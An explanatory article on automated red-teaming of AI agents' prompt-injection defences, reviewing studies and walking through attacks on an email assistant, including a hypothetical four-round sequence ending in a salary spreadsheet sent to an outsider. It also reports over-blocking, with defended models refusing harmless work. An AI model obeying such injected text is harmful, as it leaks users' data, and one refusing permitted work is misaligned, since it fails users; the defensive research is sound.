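# Automated, scheduled red-teaming of an AI agent's own defences with language models

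## The agent, its sanitiser and the scheduled attack loop

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things such as read mail, browse the web and run code. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, who can put instructions in an email or a web page in the hope that the agent will follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection, or often indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from cases where the user types the hostile text. Operators usually add a sanitiser, which cleans, flags, rewrites or blocks untrusted content before the agent's model reads it. Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it. In automated, scheduled red-teaming, other language models write new attacks on the sanitiser and the agent behind it, for example every night or after every change.

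One example of such an agent is an email assistant that can read its user's mail, search the user's files and send mail in the user's name. Its sanitiser first normalises each incoming email into plain text, then runs a classifier over the text, and finally passes whatever the classifier lets through to a model that rewrites it without the instructions. The user asks for a summary of the unread mail. An attacker has sent one of those emails and, below some pleasantries, asks the assistant to find the salary spreadsheet and send it to an outside address. If every defence fails, the user still gets a good summary and may never learn that the assistant sent the spreadsheet.

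Researchers use settings much like this one. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) invited experts to attack an email agent that could read, search and send emails in *CommandSans*. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who knows that the user regularly asks for a mail summary and sends emails written with that request in mind.

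### Why an agent obeys what it reads

The model behind the assistant receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's email as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Developers mark the parts with role tags (system, user, tool output and so on) and train the model to follow instructions from some roles and treat text from others only as information. This training works imperfectly, and Shi and colleagues say the same of current models in general.

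In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never parses the data as a command. A prompt has no such separation, and the model enforces no security boundary between instructions and data.

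In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) give the most detailed account of what goes wrong inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier (a probe) to recognise the tag from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only how the tag itself affects the model's state. They then applied the probe to real user messages placed inside tool-output tags, which is roughly how an injected email reaches a model. If tags governed how the model reads text, the probe should have classified these messages as "tool". Across four models, it instead assigned "user" an average probability of 76–88% and "tool" never more than 20%, so text that sounds like a user registers as user text even when it is tagged as something else.

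The agents' behaviour followed the same pattern. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, using the same command in many different framings, the attack worked 2% of the time where the probe's "user" score was lowest and 70% where it was highest. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues reworded injected text that imitated the target model's own reasoning, removing the imitation but keeping the argument. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which is decent evidence that style causes the failure and doesn't just accompany it.

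The probes cover models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the mechanism in larger models remains a guess. Plain injections also mostly fail against recent models, with success rates of 0–2% on all but one of those in the file-stealing test. Ye and colleagues attribute that resistance to memorised attack patterns rather than an understanding of where text comes from, and they point to the human testers and adaptive attacks that still succeed nearly every time.

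A good sanitiser is hard to build because a hostile instruction can be worded in endless ways, so matching text against a list of fixed strings is not enough. The same sentence can also be hostile in one task and necessary in another. If the user says "send the report to the address in the meeting notes", the assistant should act on an address inside a document. Business mail is also full of instructions to people. In one training example from Das and colleagues, a letter tells its human recipient to post an application and make a payment, and then includes a line meant for the recipient's email assistant. Only that line counts as an injection. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, add that a message full of blatant injection language may cause no tool call, while one that looks like ordinary scheduling text succeeds.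 The filter therefore has to predict, from the text alone, how the text will affect a different model.

### What a sanitiser takes in and gives out

A normaliser is an ordinary program, with no model in it, that converts raw HTML and Unicode into plain text in one standard form. It drops text that a web page makes invisible or places off-screen, removes zero-width characters, and replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets with the usual ones. It does not remove attacks written in plain, visible English. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of injections in social-web pages, reports that this kind of cleaning makes models follow planted instructions less often, though it may reduce recall by removing some relevant material too. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends keeping the raw version, comparing it with the cleaned one and logging every dropped character, because a difference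 between the two is itself a warning sign.

Some sanitisers go further, using fixed rules to delete whatever matches a known pattern. In *SPILLWAY*, Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) built one that removes forged conversation headers and regions that resemble instructions, leaves a placeholder, and stores the removed text as evidence for later checks. Such rules are fast and, as *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) notes, precise on vocabulary that is already known. Lim and colleagues tested theirs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks, but one of the sanitiser's rules matches the exact delimiters of AgentDojo's standard attack. Its success against that attack is therefore weak evidence of how the rules would do against an attacker who writes something else.

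A classifier scores a string, and a threshold turns the score into "pass" or "block". *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) evaluates a version that receives one input at a time, keeps no memory, and has no access to what the model does next. Classifiers handle paraphrase better than rules do, but they are weak when the right decision depends on context. Meta first designed the classifier in *LlamaFirewall* (2025), its open-source set of guardrails for agents, to detect any hijacking of the agent's goal. This produced too many false alarms without information about the user's intent, so Meta narrowed the next version to explicit attack techniques.

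A rewriter edits the text it receives so that the agent can carry on working. The simplest kind is a general-purpose language model with a prompt. In *CausalArmor* (2026), that model receives the user's request, the name of the tool and the untrusted content, and must return only the cleaned content. The "tool-output firewall" in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) is similar. The rewriter can take the user's task into account, but it is also a model that follows instructions, and it might follow the hostile ones it has to read.

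Das and colleagues avoided that risk by training a small model of 279 million parameters that cannot follow instructions. It labels each token as part of an instruction to an AI system or not, and a program deletes the tokens labelled as instructions. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) also locates and removes the injected tokens. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) instead extracts only the data the agent needs, such as an email address, in a strict format and discards the rest. This idea is appealing but less useful for the email assistant, which needs the prose itself when the task is to summarise a message.

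### How sanitisers fail

Over-blocking is easy to underrate because a test made up only of attacks cannot detect it. Das and colleagues ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo with no attacks present, and it completed 69% of its tasks without a blocking detector but only 7% with one. The same detector let through none of the benchmark's attacks, but it seems to have done so mostly by stopping the agent from doing anything. Das and colleagues were promoting an alternative to blocking detectors, which may have biased the comparison, but the gap is very large and they found it with two other models as well. Their own sanitiser, which deletes tokens, left GPT-4o's utility intact and cut the attack success rate from 34.67% to 5.80%, or to 3.48% in a version with extra training.

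This problem doesn't show up in the usual accuracy figures. Shire and Kim had a detector with an F1 above 0.98 (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are right; 1 is perfect), but it still blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects from public collections. They tried every threshold on the three detectors they had trained, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or more while keeping false alarms on that set at 10% or less. The set is a stress test, so these results don't estimate the false alarm rate in ordinary traffic. They do suggest that the legitimate mail most at risk in the email assistant is mail about security, such as the security team's phishing warnings.

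Training on harmless prompts that resemble attacks reduces false alarms, but studies disagree about how much. Hashmi and colleagues cut false alarms from 65.2% to 0.6% on NotInject, a collection of 339 harmless prompts containing suspicious words, by adding examples from NotInject to the training data. Shire and Kim found that the same method nearly eliminated false alarms on curated look-alikes but left most of them in place on harmless text from elsewhere, so the 0.6% probably understates the false-alarm rate in a real inbox. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms on NotInject for its own classifier, LLaDA-Guard, while the rate for a competing classifier, Granite, rose to 10.6% on the prompts with the most trigger words. Over-blocking is evidently avoidable, at least on this small dataset.

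The most obvious way for a sanitiser to fail is to miss an attack. In the expert test of *CommandSans*, the attackers had the source code, though not the trained weights, and could see which parts of their email the sanitiser had flagged. One of their 360 submissions succeeded, by presenting orders to the assistant as rules supposedly imposed by a third party. Das and colleagues concede that a sanitiser that looks for instructions to an AI will not find any in such a text. One in 360 is a low success rate for people working by hand, but it is less reassuring if a machine can make thousands of attempts overnight.

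The remaining attacks in that test succeeded because the classifier and the agent's model processed the same email differently. They split text into tokens in different ways, so a large model may correctly process a string that a small classifier breaks into meaningless fragments. Invisible characters can cause the same mismatch, as can an engineer who gives the classifier the normalised text and the agent the original. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends routinely testing that the safety component and the production model handle unusual characters alike. *LlamaFirewall* hardened its classifier's tokenisation. Das and colleagues retrained their classifier on text with random characters and tags mixed in, and this retraining stopped every variant of this kind that had worked before.

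### What stands behind the sanitiser

Some attacks will get through, so operators add further layers. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) lists model hardening (training the agent's own model to ignore planted instructions), checks on inputs and outputs, and system-level guardrails. Shi and colleagues report there that they hardened Gemini without noticeable harm to its other abilities. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that StruQ, an academic method of defence training, did cause harm. The model refused about 70% of harmless samples that contained words such as "ignore" or "override", including documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files, though with only 61 samples the exact figure means little. Both results can hold, because Shi and colleagues claim only that a developer who makes a concerted effort can avoid the damage.

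Limits on tools are cruder and more dependable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent that cannot send email "cannot be hijacked into sending email". The email assistant has to send mail, so its operator needs a narrower limit. Half of *SPILLWAY* is such a limit, a program that checks the recipient before a message goes out. An address passes if the user named it, or if it arrived in a structured field, such as the sender line of an email, and does not also appear in free text. An address that appears only in the body of a message normally fails. A few fixed exceptions and a model that can reconsider refusals allow legitimate cases like the address in the meeting notes, but the model cannot reconsider an address the sanitiser has already removed. Lim and colleagues recorded no successful redirection under AgentDojo's standard attack on any of three models. The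 check does not detect false content sent to a legitimate recipient.

The last layer is the user. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company's browser agent should ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as a purchase or an email, and OpenAI urges users to check what they are approving. In the example, a confirmation request that shows an unfamiliar address and an attached salary file would probably stop the attack, if the user reads it. The NCSC's advice favours such layers. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the agency's warning that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and that defenders should work on reducing its impact. The NCSC calls the models "confusable deputies", according to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly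 mitigated' UK NCSC warns*.

### Once round the loop

A test starts from a scenario, which specifies a user request, a place where an attacker could insert text, and an outcome that must not happen. In the example these are the request for a summary, one email in the inbox, and the salary spreadsheet leaving the company. The attacker model, a language model that writes the attacks, generates an email from the scenario. A test program sets up dummy files and a dummy inbox, inserts the email among harmless ones, and runs the target. The target may be the sanitiser alone or the whole agent with all its defences. The program records the email as it arrived, the text after each stage of the sanitiser, and every tool call.

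A success check then decides whether the attack worked. Where possible, the check is an ordinary program that tests whether the send tool ran with the attacker's address and the contents of the spreadsheet. Shi and colleagues define theirs as a function that returns 1 if the agent's output contains the target call, in the correct format and with the private data in it, and 0 otherwise. Lim and colleagues require that the environment actually changed, since a call that a defence blocked may still appear in the transcript. Where no program can decide, a language model called a judge scores the attempt. A judge can also explain why an attempt failed, and the attacker model can use the explanation in its next draft. An attack that changes in response to the target in this way is called an adaptive attack.

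The program stores each successful attack with its scenario, its transcript and the version of every component. A person reviews it to see whether the success is real and which weakness it exposes. For example, the classifier may have passed the email because the request sat inside a quoted reply. An engineer changes the classifier, the rewriter or the list of permitted recipients. The program then reruns the stored attack, along with a similar but legitimate email to check whether the fix blocks legitimate mail. After that, the attacker model searches for new attacks.

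OpenAI and Google each run a programme of this general kind. Shi and colleagues found their first successful injections by hand, but stopped relying on manual work because the models behaved too randomly and changed too fast for people to keep up. These problems are the main argument for running attacks on a schedule, since a result from March describes only the model, prompt and sanitiser in use at that time.

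### ASR and ASR@k

The basic measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. Suppose the attacker model makes $k$ attempts in each of $N$ scenarios, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if attempt $j$ in scenario $i$ passed the success check and 0 if it didn't. Counted over attempts,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}.$$

ASR@k is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the $k$ attempts worked:

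$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j \le k} s_{ij}.$$

ASR and ASR@k can differ widely. With 100 scenarios, ten attempts in each and 40 successes in all, the ASR is 4%. ASR@10 is also 4% if all the successes fell in four scenarios, but 40% if they fell in 40 different ones. If every attempt had the same independent 4% chance of success, the expected ASR@10 would be $1-0.96^{10}$, about 34%, and the expected ASR@50 about 87%. Real attempts aren't independent (an adaptive attacker learns, and some scenarios never break), so the operator has to measure ASR@k rather than compute it from the ASR.

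Authors also use "ASR" for other percentages. Shi and colleagues, for example, report the percentage of unseen test conversations in which their single best attack works. The choice of target, such as the defence alone or the whole system, matters at least as much. Hashmi and colleagues broke down 370,724 submissions from the first phase of LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people attacked an email assistant. The assistant retrieved 97.7% of the hostile emails, 50.6% got past the defence, 11.1% led to a tool call, and 0.8%, or about 3,000 emails, achieved the attacker's full aim. The same attacks therefore have a success rate of about half against the defence and under 1% against the whole system.

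Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, warn that the attack success rate (ASR) from one session may not be reproducible, and suggest using several successive runs as the benchmark. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same email can fail against the assistant in one run and succeed in the next, even if the system hasn't changed.

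## Generating attacks by prompting and search

An ordinary language model with a suitable prompt can serve as the attacker model. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, where one model wrote test questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot and a classifier found tens of thousands of offensive replies. In the simplest version, every question came from the same fixed prompt, so earlier results could not influence later questions. Another version added questions that had already drawn offensive replies to the prompt as examples.

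*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, a method that bases its whole search on such feedback. PAIR produces jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to write something its developer forbids. The attacker model receives a goal and writes a prompt, and a program sends it to the target. A judge scores the reply from 1 to 10. The attacker model then reads its own prompt, the reply and the score, notes what went wrong, and writes a revision. PAIR often needed fewer than twenty queries to produce a jailbreak.

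In a single line of revisions, an early mistake can spoil all the later ones. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). At every step, the attacker model writes several revisions of each prompt, and a judge discards those that have drifted from the goal. The program sends only the rest to the target, then keeps the highest-scoring ones as the starting points for the next step.

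Newer attackers have mostly overtaken PAIR and TAP. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) leaves both out of the comparison with its own attacker because more recent attackers had equal or better reported results. Nearly all of the newer attackers still write an attack, run it, read the result and revise, and they differ mainly in what the attacker model gets to read.

### What the attacker model is told

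A stranger who emails the assistant sees almost nothing of what happens next. An operator testing its own system can show the attacker model much more, and each piece of information changes which attacks the search tries next.

An attacker model that knows the user's task can present the hostile request as the next step of that task. Damianakis and Psounis supply both the user's request and the attacker's goal in every scenario, a setting they call deliberately permissive. In their stricter tests of Gemini, Shi and colleagues allow the attacker to know the user's request but not the private data or the earlier conversation, so one email has to work across many conversations. The permissive setting is better for finding any remaining weakness, while the strict one is closer to the threat of a single email sent to thousands of people.

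Seeing the surrounding document helps the attacker model write an injection that fits it. In AUTOPI, a program takes the document from the last transcript, replaces the previous injection with a placeholder, and shows the attacker model the result. The model can then write a request at the end of a news story that reads like part of the story. Against the email assistant, this tests whether the classifier detects hostile requests or only text that looks out of place.

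The sanitiser can give the search several kinds of feedback. If it returns only "blocked", the attacker model has to try something else. With a numerical score, the program can keep whichever variant scored lowest and work down towards the threshold. The text after each stage is more informative still, since it shows which sentence the rewriter deleted. With all three, the search may settle on emails that pass the sanitiser but have no effect on the agent. Most of the emails that got past the defence in the LLMail-Inject contest failed later on, so a search that rewards only passing the sanitiser would mostly collect harmless emails. The search therefore has to score the outcome of the whole run as well.

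Given the reason an attack failed, the attacker model can revise it in the right direction. AUTOPI's judge picks from a fixed set of failure modes, such as "ignored as data" or "flagged as out of place", and adds one factual sentence. Text ignored as data needs to look more like an instruction, while text flagged as out of place needs to look less like one. Without the reason, the attacker model could not choose between these changes. Damianakis and Psounis also instruct the judge not to suggest a fix, so that the attacker model keeps to the technique under test.

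### What later rounds add

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Its benchmark, also listed in the ICML 2026 programme, has 21 scenarios. Each gives the defending model a job, an input that the attacker controls, and a forbidden outcome that a program can check. In one, the defender weighs reviews of a scientific paper and the attacker writes the authors' rebuttal. In another, a coding assistant's context contains a previous user's password.

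Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played attacker and defender in every combination, five times per scenario, for 945 battles in all. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read its earlier attempts, the replies and the scorer's feedback. The defender started afresh each time. After one round, the attack success rate was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, it was 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. Jain and colleagues give slightly higher figures, 8.3–19.0%, in the ICML abstract. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so attacks could have succeeded more often with more rounds.

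Jain and colleagues tested whether attackers benefit from feedback or only from having more attempts, since 15 attempts will beat one even if the attacker learns nothing. On three scenarios, they gave all attackers 15 attempts but hid the earlier attempts and replies from half of them. The attackers that could see the history won 13 of 36 battles, and the others won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had repaired, but 11 to 0 is still a large gap. The experiment is small and covers hand-picked scenarios, but it is the clearest evidence here that the attackers' success comes from the feedback rather than the number of attempts.

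In another experiment on three scenarios, the defender lost 57.4% of battles when it started afresh and 31.5% when it remembered the earlier rounds. An email assistant that opens a new session for every summary is like the defender that started afresh, since an attacker can send it a different email every day.

The choice of attacker model made a large difference. Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as attacker, Gemini 38 and GPT-5.4 17. Pooling all three gave 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, but took three times as many battles. Jain and colleagues did not test whether the best attacker would have found as many given the same number of battles, so the benefit of running several attacker models is plausible but unproven.

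Successful attacks were also quite specific to their targets. When Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful battles unchanged, they worked again in 67.2% of trials on the same model but in only 11.8% on the other two. The models also had different weaknesses. In follow-up runs, attackers extracted the password from Opus in 30 of 60 battles and from Gemini in 3, whereas forged authority in the paper-review scenario succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 and against Opus in none. An operator who changes the model behind the assistant should therefore search for attacks again, even if the overall success rates for the old and new models look similar.

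These battles involved no real tools. An attack succeeded if the defender's output contained something forbidden, such as the password or an undeserved approval, so the percentages don't apply to an agent that sends mail.

### Google DeepMind's attack suite

Shi and colleagues tested Gemini with agents that do call tools. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes three of their attacks, and the longer Gemini paper adds a fourth. For each scenario, Shi and colleagues wrote 2,000 synthetic conversations containing private data, such as a passport number. The search tried each candidate injection on a random batch of 25 to 50 conversations, which favoured injections that work generally over ones that exploit a quirk of one conversation. Shi and colleagues then tested the best injection on conversations the search had not used.

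Actor Critic resembles PAIR but needs the target's probabilities. One model proposes injections, and another suggests improvements based on the score

$$\text{score} = \overline{\log p}(\text{malicious call}) - \overline{\log p}(\text{refusal}),$$

where each term is the average log-probability per token of a fixed piece of text. The score is a poor guide. Averaging can hide a very unlikely first token, without which the call never starts, and a harmless change in spacing or quotation marks lowers the score even though the call would still work. Shi and colleagues tried several variants and none made the search noticeably more efficient.

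Beam Search also needs probabilities, but it doesn't need an attacker model. It starts with a plain request and adds random tokens to the end. It keeps tokens that make the malicious call more likely and carries a small set of the best candidates forward. The resulting prompts end in gibberish, which a person would spot but a sanitiser might miss.

The third attack adapts TAP and uses only the target's text output. The original TAP scored replies by how harmful they were. Here, a tool call either leaks the data or doesn't, and a judging model had trouble ranking the failures. Shi and colleagues replaced the judge's score with edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn the target's output into the wanted call. A reply that makes the right call without the private data then ranks above an unrelated one, so the search can refine attempts that almost worked.

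Linear Generation, the fourth attack, takes injections that already work and uses a model to rewrite them for dozens of new situations. It can produce many thousands of varied injections, while the other three produce a handful. Shi and colleagues used it mainly to make training data for Gemini 2.5.

With no defences around Gemini 2.0, TAP's best injection worked on more than 94% of test conversations in nine of twelve settings, and a highly successful injection cost the attacker under $10. The exceptions are a good reason to run a suite of attacks. When the attacker had to fit the injection into JSON, a structured data format, and wanted a password-reset token by email, TAP succeeded 12.4% of the time and Beam Search 86.4%. Even a crude method, randomly changing capitals and dropping vowels for 100 steps, raised one simple injection's success from 4% to 32% on validation conversations.

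Shi and colleagues then added eight defences, one at a time, in a calendar scenario. For each, they first reused injections found against the undefended model, then ran new searches with the defence in place. The table gives the success rate of the best injection, in per cent, before and after this adaptation.

| Defence | Actor Critic | Beam Search | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 46.2 → 59.8 | 34.4 → 66.6 | 67.6 → 98.4 |
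| Spotlighting (marks retrieved text as untrusted) | 18.0 → 82.4 | 13.0 → 64.8 | 75.2 → 82.2 |
| Paraphrasing by another model | 53.0 → 31.2 | 17.6 → 4.8 | 77.4 → 95.2 |
| Warning after the retrieved text | 5.8 → 8.4 | 0.2 → 0.0 | 1.2 → 10.8 |
| Perplexity filter (flags improbable text) | 65.4 → 75.0 | 97.8 → 68.0 | 99.8 → 62.4 |
| Self-reflection by the same model | 44.2 → 54.6 | 21.2 → 66.2 | 18.0 → 26.0 |
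| Classifier comparing retrieved text and response | 68.2 → 5.0 | 0.4 → 14.8 | 37.6 → 10.8 |
| Classifier comparing user request and response | 0.2 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 3.0 |

Shi and colleagues' figures show that adapting the attacks raised the success rate in 15 of the 24 cases and left it unchanged in one. Some of the increases were very large. Spotlighting seemed fairly effective against the original Actor Critic injections but failed against the adapted ones. Adapted TAP beat paraphrasing, the defence most like the email assistant's rewriter, in 95.2% of conversations.

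An attacker who can adapt can always fall back on the old injection, so the eight decreases must reflect a worse search. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences make the feedback too noisy to guide the search but don't make the model safe. With the perplexity filter, for example, a tester who ran only adaptive TAP would have reported a success rate of 62.4%, although an existing injection worked 99.8% of the time. An operator should therefore run both old and new attacks and judge the defence by whichever succeeds more often.

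Testing a model only with old attacks can make it look much more robust than it is. Injections found against Gemini 2.0 worked 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5, whose training included attacks from this suite. A new TAP search against Gemini 2.5 then reached success rates of 53.6% in an email scenario and 94.6% in a calendar scenario. The old injections covered other tools, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but Shi and colleagues concede that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the new search.

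### AUTOPI's sweep of techniques

A search that follows success tends to stay near whatever worked first. This is a problem for anyone measuring robustness, because an attacker needs only one technique that works. Suppose $R_c$ is the share of scenarios in which a system survives the best possible attacker who uses only techniques from class $c$. A test that covers some set $S$ of the full set of classes $C$ can at most find the weakest class in $S$:

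$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \ge \min_{c \in C} R_c.$$

The test overstates robustness whenever the weakest class lies outside $S$. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one technique, forging the boundaries between turns of a conversation. The general attacker could also have used that technique but evidently didn't use it enough.

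AUTOPI deals with this by working through PIATLAS, an earlier taxonomy by the same two researchers that sorts injections by how their text is built. Its six classes cover text that is presented as an instruction, imitates another source, hides its meaning, gives a social reason to comply, sets up a fictional situation, or specifies the form of the reply. These classes divide into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Technique coverage is the share of the 34 techniques for which at least one attack worked.

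For each scenario the program can go through three phases:

1. It tries an optional seed, a fixed injection that needs no attacker model. On AgentDojo this is the benchmark's standard attack.
2. It sweeps the taxonomy. For each of the 132 sub-techniques, the attacker model receives the definition, at most one example, the user's task and the attacker's goal, and writes one short line. The program skips lines that it can't parse or that leave out the goal.
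3. It refines the failures. The attacker model writes three new variants of each failed line, using the same sub-technique, after reading the judge's diagnoses and the most recent failed versions.

A full run can therefore take $1 + 132 \times 4 = 529$ attempts. The run stops at the first success, and the sweep starts with the techniques that Damianakis and Psounis thought most likely to work. In one AgentDojo scenario, the user asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, and the attacker wants the agent to send a phishing link. The seventh attempt, which imitated an automated status message, succeeded.

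The operator can also drop the sweep and spend the whole budget rewriting the seed. Damianakis and Psounis ran this seed strategy with up to 601 attempts per scenario and compared it with the full sweep, a sweep without refinement, and other recent attackers. Of the other attackers, PIMiner collects a library of strategies before the attack, and Climbing the Hill (CtH) uses an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows results on AgentDojo's 949 scenarios with Qwen3.6-35B as the target, an open-weight model that also served as AUTOPI's attacker model and judge.

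| Attacker | Techniques that worked, of 34 | Scenarios broken | GPU-seconds per attempt, training included |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI, sweep and refinement | 31 | 42.9% | 0.6 |
| AUTOPI, sweep only | 26 | 24.4% | 0.6 |
| AUTOPI, seed strategy | 20 | 68.2% | 0.6 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 57.3% | 14.5 |
| CtH | 21 | 84.1% | at least 4.7 |

The success rates were measured at similar total cost, which allowed 529 attempts per scenario for the full sweep but only 41 for CtH. The technique counts for CtH and PIMiner come from longer runs of 100 attempts, so the smaller budget doesn't explain why they covered fewer techniques. CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as the full sweep, but over 99% of CtH's successes included a claim of authority. Only the full sweep succeeded with a fictional frame or another language.

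The seed strategy did well partly because its seed, AgentDojo's standard attack, suits AgentDojo. Damianakis and Psounis tried the same seed on IPI Arena, a benchmark with 41 scenarios, and it broke none. With 529 attempts, rewriting the seed broke 12 scenarios and the full sweep broke 14. An operator testing a private email assistant probably has no ready-made seed of that quality, which favours the sweep.

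A scenario in which no attack succeeds takes a little over five GPU-minutes, at 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt. This includes the compute for a mid-sized target running locally. Using a hosted model adds fees.

Claude Haiku 5.5, a hosted model, was much harder to break. On a sample of 97 scenarios, the full sweep broke six, CtH and PIMiner broke five each, and the seed alone broke four. Damianakis and Psounis report that AUTOPI's success rate was 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', a difference of only one or two scenarios. The full sweep also had up to 529 attempts per scenario, compared with 100 for CtH. It covered nine techniques and CtH covered seven, but these counts also rest on a handful of successes. The results are better evidence of Haiku's resistance than of how the attackers rank.

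### Is the coverage figure circular?

AUTOPI writes its attacks from PIATLAS, and its coverage score counts PIATLAS categories, so a high score could simply reflect the instructions given to the attacker model. To address this, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label every attacker's successful injections three times from the text alone, with the author and intended technique hidden. A label normally counts if two of the three runs agree. Of the sweep's successes, 73% were labelled with the sub-technique the attacker model had been asked to use, so the labels don't merely repeat the instructions.

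They also compared equal numbers of successes, since an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. With 98 successes each, AUTOPI's full sweep covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5. AUTOPI still led, but its margin over PIMiner fell from nine techniques to 2.5. On IPI Arena, with eight successes each, PIMiner led AUTOPI by 16.9 techniques to 8.8. PIMiner uses about five techniques per injection there and AUTOPI fewer than two, which gives PIMiner an advantage in small samples.

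In a final check that didn't use the taxonomy, Damianakis and Psounis masked the attacker's goal in each injection and measured how much the injections differed, using two text-embedding models. Across all AgentDojo scenarios, the full sweep's and PIMiner's injections were about equally varied according to one model, and PIMiner's were more varied according to the other. On the scenarios that the seed doesn't break, the full sweep's were more varied according to both. Taken together, the checks support a real advantage in variety for the full sweep, but a smaller one than 31 against 22 suggests.

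The main AUTOPI experiments had no sanitiser around the target. Damianakis and Psounis replayed successful injections, once each and unchanged, against three system-level defences. On the 351 scenarios that all three support, 7.7% of the injections worked again against Progent, 2.6% against DRIFT and 8.3% against ROPE. These figures are lower bounds, given the effect of adaptation in the Gemini tests, because AUTOPI did not adapt to any of these defences. To test a sanitiser properly, an operator has to include it in the loop that generates the attacks.

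### Four rounds against the email assistant

Suppose the operator of the email assistant does this, again using the scenario of the mail summary and the salary spreadsheet. The attacker model is given the user's request, and after each round it receives the output of each sanitiser stage and the judge's diagnosis. The four rounds below are hypothetical.

In the first round, the attacker model hides the request in part of the email that a mail program would not display. The normaliser removes the hidden text, so the classifier receives an ordinary message about a meeting. The judge's report shows that the request never got beyond the first stage. From this, the attacker model can infer that the request has to be visible, but it gets no information about the wording.

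In the second round, the request is written openly as a direct order to the assistant to put the user's task aside. The normaliser leaves it intact, but the classifier scores it far above the threshold and blocks the email. The judge's diagnosis is that the text was recognisable as an attack. The attacker model could now reword the order, as a seed strategy would, or switch to a different technique.

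The attacker model then changes technique. The third email imitates an automated notice from the mail system and presents sending the file as a routine step after an error. The classifier passes the email because nothing in it resembles the attacks the classifier was built to detect. However, the rewriter also receives the user's request, and it deletes the one sentence that asks for an action. The assistant summarises what remains. The attacker model can see which sentence failed by comparing the text before and after the rewriter.

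For the fourth email, the attacker model replaces the request with an obligation. It writes, as background to a salary review, that company procedure requires sending a copy of the spreadsheet to an outside firm. No sentence addresses the assistant. The classifier passes the email, and the rewriter keeps the passage because it reads like information that belongs in a summary. The assistant then finds the file and sends it. The approach is much the same as that of the third-party rules that got through in the expert test of *CommandSans*.

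The stage records matter most after the third round. If the attacker model had received only the result that the attempt failed, it might have gone back to disguising the email from the classifier, which had already let the email through.

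## Attack models trained by reinforcement learning

In the four-round example, the attacker model learned only from its prompt. Its weights stayed the same, so the next night's run would start without anything it had learned. Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The attacker model writes many attacks, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write attacks like those that scored well. The trained model may then need only a few attempts to succeed in a scenario that was not in its training.

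### Why success alone teaches so little

The attackers in this section that publish their training method use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which developers also use to train models on mathematics and code. For each scenario, the attacker model writes a group of $K$ attacks. The success check gives attack $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and the program compares that reward with the rest of the group:

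$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes attacks with a positive $A_i$, called the advantage, more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

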